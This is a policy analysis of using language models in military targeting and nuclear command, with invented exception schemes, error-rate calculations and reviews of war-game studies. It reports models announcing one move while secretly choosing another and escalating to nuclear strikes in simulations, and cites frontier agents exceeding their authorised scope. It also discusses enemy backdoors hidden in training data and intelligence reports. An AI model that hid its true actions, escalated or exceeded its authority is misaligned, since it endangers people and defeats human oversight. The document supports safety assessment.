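| Exception | Who proposes or uses it | What it permits | Evidence it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work only | Boulanin; the Navy's former information chief | Tasks whose errors cannot injure anyone | A classification of each task, and a check that drafts do not reach targeting databases |
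| Conventional checker | Bloomfield and Rushby; the former official in The Cipher Brief | Safety-related work whose output a verified program can block | Tests or proof of the checker, and a measure of what it misses |
| Insulated network | Khlaaf and colleagues | Military models with no commercial base | Complete data records, error rates and tests for leaks |
| Time-limited waiver | Senior officials, under existing rules | A stated use despite a missing requirement | A risk assessment, and a plan to fill the gap before the waiver expires |
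| Contract limits | Anthropic and, by its own account, OpenAI | Everything outside the named exclusions | Usage records that an auditor can inspect |
| Statutory limits | Slotkin; the Senate committee | Everything outside the bans, on the committee's conditions | Realistic tests by an office with enough staff |

### Cummings's moratorium and her case for testing

Missy Cummings, the engineering professor who compares AI weapons with self-driving cars, has argued both for and against a ban within a few months. Her position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025), calls for governments and other organisations to prohibit generative AI from controlling, directing, guiding or governing any weapon, on the spot or remotely. The ban would last until engineers can model and predict hallucinations, the fabrications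 that such models produce. She argues that generative AI is inherently unreliable and therefore unsuitable wherever its failures could kill.

In February 2026 Cummings wrote that weapons with AI need rigorous governance and testing rather than outright bans, partly because AI has so many civilian uses. She wants governments to pay for physical test ranges and to agree on standard evaluations with other countries.

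The two positions are compatible because they differ in scope. Her 2026 preference concerns AI in weapons as a whole, including image recognisers that sort vehicles into fixed categories, which testers know how to score. The moratorium concerns only generative AI, which in 2026 she again calls highly unsuitable for weapons. The condition for ending it is that engineers know when and how often a model will fabricate, even if it still does so sometimes, and they could show this only by testing.

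That condition is very close to a claim for which the headquarters' safety case lacked evidence, that the model is wrong no more often in use than in the test. If a headquarters could predict the model's errors on new kinds of report, it could support that claim and also satisfy Cummings.

It is debatable whether her moratorium covers target briefs, since a brief does not steer a missile but may supply its target coordinates. Her reason would cover the briefs, because a wrong one can kill, but it would also cover medical advice and many other uses of language models. A supporter of the headquarters could fairly answer that engineers manage many unreliable components by surrounding them with reliable ones. The exception below relies on that answer and assumes that the model cannot be trusted about any protected site.

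### An exception for the target briefs

In this invented exception, the model no longer judges whether a site is a military target.

| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Signature | The service's acquisition executive accepts the risk by name, with the formal agreement of the officers who will use the tool. |
| Permitted task | One frozen version of the model summarises reports about sites that an analyst has already nominated, in fixed fields, with a document number for every factual claim. |
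| Forbidden tasks | The model may not propose or rank sites, state whether a site is military, write a legal justification or send anything to another system. |
| Checker | The wrapper withholds any brief whose target is within 500 metres of a listed protected site, whose list is more than 24 hours old, or whose coordinates disagree. |
| Officer's review | The officer consults a source outside the targeting database and writes the judgment himself, for no more than 40 sites a shift. |
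| Stopping rule | Use stops after one confirmed wrong approval, two missed test errors, or a week in which the wrapper catches more than 40 protected sites. Staff then recheck every approved brief that nobody has yet acted on. |
| Change of model | Permission ends when anyone changes the weights, system prompt, filters or retrieval software, and returns only after the tests have been repeated. |
| Expiry | Permission ends after 90 days. |

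The numbers come from a calculation that gives the model no credit. Suppose, as before, that 1 brief in 50 concerns a protected site, and assume that every one of those briefs reaches the wrapper wrongly describing the site as military. If the wrapper's list contains 19 in 20 protected sites, and the officer recognises 9 in 10 of the rest, the share of briefs that are both wrong and approved is

1/50 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

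which just meets the limit. A backdoor in the model would not change the result, provided that it could not write anything more misleading than the errors used to test the officer.

To support the two figures with 95 percent confidence overall, 72 independently found protected sites must all appear on the headquarters' list, and its officers must catch all 36 planted errors. The planted errors must concern sites missing from the list. These will often be new or badly recorded schools, which the officers are also most likely to miss.

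The calculation depends on the share of briefs that concern protected sites. If the fighting moves into a city and that share rises to 1 in 10, the same safeguards let through 1 wrong brief in 2,000, five times the limit. The headquarters can watch for this by counting the protected sites the wrapper catches. At 200 briefs a day, the wrapper should catch about 27 a week if the share has not changed, and chance alone would rarely push the count above 40.

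The stopping rule relies on planted errors because an analyst who audits 60 of the 1,400 briefs in a week would see only about 4 percent of any wrong approvals. The headquarters plants three errors a week among the live briefs. If the officers began catching only half of them, the second miss would come after four planted errors on average, in the second week. A separate program must block every planted brief after the officer's decision, because an approved one could otherwise lead to a strike.

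A 90-day exception covers 18,000 briefs. A system exactly at the limit would produce about two wrong approvals, and the acquisition executive should see that number before signing. A record without known mistakes would not justify renewal, since even if all 18,000 briefs were confirmed correct, that would show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 6,000. Twelve weeks of planted errors would, however, give the headquarters 36 new results on how well its officers catch them.

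A day's 200 briefs would still need five officers, so a sponsor could object that this removes much of the benefit. But if the model is worth having only when one officer approves all 200 in a shift, the benefit comes from the lack of checking.

### How exceptions fail

A permitted use tends to widen. In *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, an essay for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Getto (2026) writes that the Pentagon bought chatbots as administrative assistants in 2025 and soon began bringing them into command decisions. This simplifies the history, because Anthropic had supplied Claude to the department since 2024, but the pattern could easily recur on a small scale. For example, on a busy morning at the headquarters, a staff officer might ask the model which summaries look most urgent. The request seems administrative, but the ranking determines which sites the officers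 examine carefully and which they reach at the end of a shift.

The headquarters can prevent this by giving staff a form that accepts only a site number. For weapons, Boulanin recommends similar limits on target types, area and duration that the system itself cannot change. The model also needs limits that it cannot get round, because evidence from 2026 shows that frontier agents do not always keep to their authorised scope. The software around the model should give it no tools, network connection or access to documents about other sites.

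An unannounced update can undo an exception even if no one at the headquarters changes anything. Suppose the vendor tightens a filter on material about children, and the summaries stop mentioning pupils. The officer has then lost the best clue that a building is a school. Comparing files would not reveal the change, because the weights are the same. Running a fixed set of test reports each week would reveal it only if some of the reports mention children. Planned changes are easier to handle. For example, an exception written for Claude inside Maven would have lapsed when the Pentagon moved that work to other models.

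Checks also become routine. Getto argues that an operator who approves a thousand recommendations in a day is rubber-stamping them, and automation bias makes that more likely. He wants Congress to require explanations that people can read before they act. His proposal that every use leave an auditable record is more useful here, because an auditor could see how long officers spent on each check and how often they opened the second source.

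Staff can also stop taking the wrapper seriously. Suppose 3 in 10 legitimate targets in a city lie within 500 metres of a listed school or clinic. If 1 in 50 briefs still concerns a protected site, the wrapper withholds about 63 briefs a day, and only about 4 of them concern a protected site. Officers who keep finding that withheld briefs are harmless will start to release them quickly, as officers reportedly ignored repeated warnings before the Minab strike. If they wrongly released half of the protected sites the wrapper had caught, and still recognised 9 in 10 of all the protected sites that reached them, about 1 brief in 950 would be wrong and approved, roughly ten times the limit. The exception should require a second person to release a withheld brief, and the headquarters should count the releases.

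Renewing an exception can also become a habit. After engineers found serious damage to a seal in one of the space shuttle's booster rockets in 1985, NASA placed a constraint on further launches. The booster's project manager waived it for six flights in a row. The commission that investigated the loss of Challenger in January 1986, which killed seven people, found that the senior officials responsible for the launch had not known about the constraint or the waivers. The headquarters' exception should therefore go back to the acquisition executive for each renewal, with the new test results and the number of earlier renewals on the first page.

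## Judging proposals for nuclear command and warning

The invented exception for target briefs has a safe fallback. If the wrapper withholds a brief, an analyst writes one by hand, and nobody attacks the site in the meantime. Many nuclear systems have no such fallback, because they can do enormous harm whether they act or fail to act. A false report of an attack could start a nuclear war, and a missed attack could leave a president no time to respond.

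Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack and carry nuclear decisions and orders. Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's earlier AI centre, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. An assessor therefore can't usefully approve or reject "AI in NC3" as a whole.

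### Nuclear uses by function

The main attempt to sort the uses is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the record of a roundtable held in February. In one of its papers, Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT and former Pentagon official, ranks the uses by risk. An assessor needs only four groups: launch and use control, attack warning, planning and advice, and maintenance.

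**Launch and use control** means authorising, sending and stopping nuclear orders. Payne (2026) states in *AI Arms and Influence* that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The nearest precedent is Perimetr, a Soviet system that followed fixed rules. Once leaders had switched it on and certain conditions were met, it would enable a launch without further action from them. Long worries that a ruler who distrusts his deputies might want an AI copy of himself to order retaliation after his death. He also ranks software that reassigns missiles during an attack, for instance when one fails at launch, among the riskier uses, even if a president has authorised it. Using AI to route orders around damaged communications is less risky. A failure in launch and use control could cause a launch nobody ordered or block one the president ordered.

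**Attack warning** already relies on automated processing of satellite and radar data. Long suggests that AI could compare new signals with past launches and add intelligence about an enemy's readiness. He thinks the added risk of a false alarm is modest compared with the risk in the present system, but he gives no figures and does not propose using a language model.

**Planning and advice** is the area where someone has explicitly proposed using a language model. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants the Pentagon to use such models to estimate how an enemy would react to each strike option. Under his proposal in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the estimate is one input among several, and people keep all authority over targets and actions. Long describes a related series of steps that starts with the Black Book, the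 binder a president would consult in a nuclear crisis. Staff could put the same pages on a tablet, add links to databases, let the software suggest information the president had not asked for, and finally let it recommend options. He thinks each step is probably riskier than the last. The danger is that a president unknowingly chooses from a distorted set of options.

**Maintenance and stockpile work** covers logistics, repairs and the care of warheads. Long suggests that AI agents could predict equipment faults and keep software and encryption keys up to date. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, already uses AI in simulations of how they age. An AI failure in this work could leave a fault undetected or leak design data. Long also thinks AI might prevent mistakes like those of 2007, when an Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed missiles across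 the United States without knowing the warheads were aboard.

Accounts seem to conflict on how far militaries have adopted AI for nuclear command and warning. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into nuclear command. Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), which revisits their 2024 article, finds that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work, although work on defending NC3 against cyberattack continues. In 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into NC3, while the roundtable's participants said that parts of NC3 already contained it.

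Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as AI. Early-warning systems have used simple pattern-recognition software for some time, but there is no public evidence that they use language models. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions, though the most sensitive projects might not appear in published requests.

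### What the law and the 2024 statement require

The main US statute, section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, declares that AI must not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". It states a policy but sets no test that a system must pass. An assessor should check whether the act for fiscal year 2027 includes the ban on AI launches in Senator Slotkin's bill.

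In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed, in a non-binding statement, that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step but describe progress among the nuclear powers as modest. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some such commitment.

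Memorandum 11, the White House's general policy of June 2026 on AI in national security, leaves Section 1638 in place, since a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum. It also keeps a duty to test AI systems and holds commanders accountable for using them lawfully. The Biden framework, which Memorandum 11 appears to have withdrawn, was more specific and forbade agencies to take a human out of the loop for actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. That ban has lapsed unless Memorandum 11 or one of its follow-on policies repeats it.

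The United States, Britain and France promised in a 2022 United Nations paper to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. Shanahan points out that a draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI made the same promise, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. Section 1638 covers only execution. Using a language model to write the president's summary of an incoming attack could therefore comply with the statute but break the 2022 promise, because the summary informs a decision without executing it.

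### What a human in the loop may not see

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because the system showed only five missiles and a real first strike would have involved far more. Suppose a language model had summarized the data for him as "Satellites report multiple launches from the United States with high confidence." The summary would have been accurate, and Petrov would still have been in the loop, but he would not have seen the number of missiles, which was the best clue that the alarm was false.

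The phrase also doesn't specify what the person must do. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), find broad support for human control but little agreement on its meaning. One government may mean that a person must approve each step, and another that a person watches and can intervene. States have also not specified which actions before the final decision need human control, so an official could keep every promise about the launch order while software selected which reports reached the president.

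Shanahan thinks the more immediate risk lies outside NC3. An analyst might use a commercial chatbot to summarise reports on a conventional crisis, and a colleague might then copy a sentence from that summary into a nuclear assessment. By the time that sentence reached a commander, nobody would know that a model had written it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would be easy to require, but hard to enforce if several people have reused the text.

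US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, wants both speed and human authority. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to people. In 2024 he had called for research into the cascading risks AI could introduce. But the two aims can conflict. If software saves ten minutes, the human check becomes stronger if the president uses them to question the warning, but weaker if the staff come to expect an answer ten minutes sooner. One of the roundtable's panellists argued that delay can calm a crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy.

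A more optimistic commentary in AI Frontiers argues that no political leader would hand over the most important decision of their life or follow a machine against their own judgment. That is a good argument against fears that leaders would delegate launch decisions to AI. It is less reassuring about AI-written summaries, because a leader who has seen only the model's account has little basis for independent judgment.

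### The King's College war games

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne, a strategy professor at King's College London, reported on simulated crises in which the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games in all. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

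Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action that could differ from the one announced. The 30 available actions, described in words, ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The study reports 95 percent for two different things, and press accounts have mixed them up. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was the game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or demonstrations, in 95 percent of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the figure for signals, while Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gives the one for weapons.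 *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives 95 percent as the share of games in which at least one side signalled, but that happened in all 21.

Both figures are per game, and the games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made some 31 choices in each. If each choice independently had a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of such games would include at least one. That doesn't account for 95 percent, but it shows that the rate per game can be much higher than the rate per decision.

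The simulation also occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent accidents and misunderstandings. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 such accidents, roughly 7 percent of all choices, and objects that the study's totals include them. Payne himself reports that accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, and that GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action both times. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

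AI Frontiers objects that the study tests a role no government would give a model. Payne concedes that the scenarios are artificial, but he told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. The study also had no human players for comparison, so it cannot show that models are more willing than humans to use nuclear weapons under these rules. Developers have since replaced all three models, and the paper had not passed peer review when Live Science covered it in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

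A much larger study by Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the defence contractor Scale AI, got very different results. It put single multiple-choice questions to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, every model recommended using a nuclear weapon less than 2 percent of the time, but the models recommended threatening to use one in 8 to 22 percent of answers. GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, reached nuclear use in 9 of its 14 appearances in Payne's games, accidents included. The same model can therefore look reckless or restrained depending on the test, and neither result predicts what it would advise a real president.

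Two findings are still useful to an assessor. First, GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 1 of its 6 appearances without a deadline and in all 8 with one. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, which may explain part of the difference, but anyone testing a model for crisis advice should vary the time pressure. Second, when Jensen's group asked each crisis question five times, reordering the options each time, the five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the questions. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this inconsistency comes from sampling, which a military user could turn off, but that would also hide the model's uncertainty.

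### Predicting an enemy's reaction

Peters accepts that computers must not make nuclear decisions, and cites the 95 percent figure himself. He imagines a model trained on Chinese decision-making and the profiles of individual leaders. For a conventional strike on a naval base on Hainan island, the model might estimate a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, 20 percent of no response, 10 percent of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2 percent of one on Hawaii. He concludes that it would be irresponsible not to use models if they can predict such reactions better than people can.

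A model's estimate of the chance of a nuclear strike is hard to check against outcomes. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on 10 percent of the days when they forecast a 10 percent chance. But to show with 95 percent confidence that the true chance of a strike on Hawaii was below 2 percent, testers would need about 150 similar crises without a strike. There have been no nuclear attacks since 1945, and Su and colleagues report wide concern that the few nuclear crises in history provide too little data to train a model.

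Human advisers have just as little evidence, so Peters could reply that their guesses are no better founded. But people would usually give such a guess in words and expect it to be debated, whereas "2 percent" looks like a measurement. A model could still help planners by listing reactions they had overlooked, which they could then judge for themselves. It should do this in peacetime, when they have time to discuss the list.

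### An invented model that summarises attack warnings

Suppose a command centre wants a fine-tuned commercial model to turn satellite data, radar data and intelligence reports into one-paragraph summaries for senior officers. Suppose also that it produces ten summaries a day, mostly about test launches and space rockets, and sets a limit of 1 seriously wrong summary in 100,000. At that rate, it would expect a seriously wrong summary about once every 27 years.

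The military safety standard gives this use its strictest grade, index 1, because a mishap would be catastrophic and the software displays information that people must act on immediately. This grade requires analysis that engineers cannot do on a language model's weights, so the missing work would be recorded as a high risk.

The training data is a bigger problem here than it was for the target briefs, because an enemy who had planted a backdoor would need it to work only once. Sensor messages have fixed formats that leave little room for a trigger, but the intelligence reports may quote text that the enemy wrote. Fine-tuning on old warning data would probably not remove the backdoor.

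By the zero-failure rule, showing that a model meets a limit of 1 failure in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without a failure. At ten summaries a day, collecting them from live use would take about 82 years. Even then, every case would be a quiet day or a false alarm, because there are no real attacks to draw on. Archives of past launches would help measure how often the model reports an attack that isn't happening, but evidence about missed attacks would have to come entirely from simulations.

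Simulation's one real advantage is that the testers know the right answers because they wrote the cases, so they avoid the months of checking that the target-brief sites needed. A hundred copies of the model could work through 300,000 cases in about a day if each case took 30 seconds.

But the number of cases overstates the evidence. Suppose experts write 200 attack scenarios and a program produces 1,500 variations of each by changing times, places and numbers. Variations of one scenario may succeed or fail together. If they do, a perfect score would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 67. Jensen's group allowed for the same problem by treating the scenario, not the answer, as the unit of analysis. Two experts wrote the group's 151 scenarios, so nobody is likely to write 300,000 that are truly different.

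The scenarios also include only attacks that the experts thought of, and a real enemy would try to do something they had not expected. A larger simulation measures the failure rate more precisely for the attacks they imagined but gives no assurance about the others.

The remaining hope is that the officers who read the model's summary will catch its errors. According to AI Frontiers, they would have roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and choose a response, and less than ten for hypersonic weapons that manoeuvre to avoid detection. If the officers compare each summary with the sensor data, the summary saves them little time. If they don't, the result depends on the model alone. The summary could also weaken an existing safeguard. The United States looks for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, usually heat-detecting satellites and ground radars. When a model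 merges both sets of data into one paragraph, a single mistake can make them seem to agree.

The centre could instead have ordinary software fill in a form with the number of missiles, the launch sites, the expected time of impact and whether each kind of sensor has confirmed the attack. Engineers can verify that software line by line, and the form would have preserved the missile count that made Petrov doubt the alarm. The language model would then only add intelligence background, where its mistakes are hardest to check in minutes. An assessor should reject the model for live warning. A scoped exception would not solve the problem, because the centre cannot safely withhold a doubtful warning.

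### Uses that could still pass

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* calls for a standard framework covering fabrication, over-reliance and information security. Testers would use data from the actual task and watch operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The memo recommends that the Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command apply the framework, and that the AI office get a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the arsenal. The framework would be a clear improvement on general benchmarks, but the memo doesn't propose a tolerable failure rate, and the AI office was short of testing staff in early 2026.

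The roundtable report recommends a separate testing regime for nuclear uses, with much higher thresholds than ordinary AI assurance requires. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on their AI tools and accept independent audits. Governments would probably resist audits of the most sensitive systems, but an auditor could at least check whether a country keeps a complete list of the AI tools that feed into its nuclear assessments. Without one, officials cannot say what the human in the loop is relying on.

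Assessors can sort the proposals without waiting for a new framework, mainly by asking whether someone can check a model's output against another source before it affects a decision.

| Proposed use of a foundation model | Could it pass now? | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering, altering or sending a nuclear strike | No | A wrong action could be irreversible, and conventional software can carry messages |
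| Summarising attack warnings during live operations | No | The evidence is all simulated, and officers have only minutes to check |
| Giving the probability of an enemy's reaction | No | Nobody can check the percentages |
| Listing possible reactions for planners in peacetime | Yes, with limits | Planners judge each item, and every later document discloses the model's part |
| Writing scenarios for exercises | Yes | Exercise data must never reach live warning screens |
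| Searching maintenance records | Yes, with limits | The model may suggest an extra inspection but never cancel one |
| Finding flaws in NC3 software | Yes, with limits | The model works on an isolated copy, and engineers reproduce each flaw |
| Helping to write warhead simulation code | Yes, with limits | Scientists check the results against test data, on a network with no outside connection |

The condition on exercises has a precedent. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked satellite and radar data, which showed no attack.

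The condition on maintenance reduces a dangerous failure to a minor one. If the model misses a fault, technicians still carry out the normal inspections, and if it reports a fault that doesn't exist, they spend an afternoon on an unnecessary check. Leaks are harder to control, because a model that has processed every missile's maintenance records also holds information about which missiles are unreliable.

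Permission for one of these uses should not carry over to another. The roundtable report proposes barriers that require new review, testing and authorisation before a support tool takes on a more sensitive job. Suppose that during a crisis a commander asks the maintenance model how many missiles would work if the president ordered a launch that night. The model would use the same records as the day before, but its answer could now affect a decision about nuclear war, and nobody has tested it for that.
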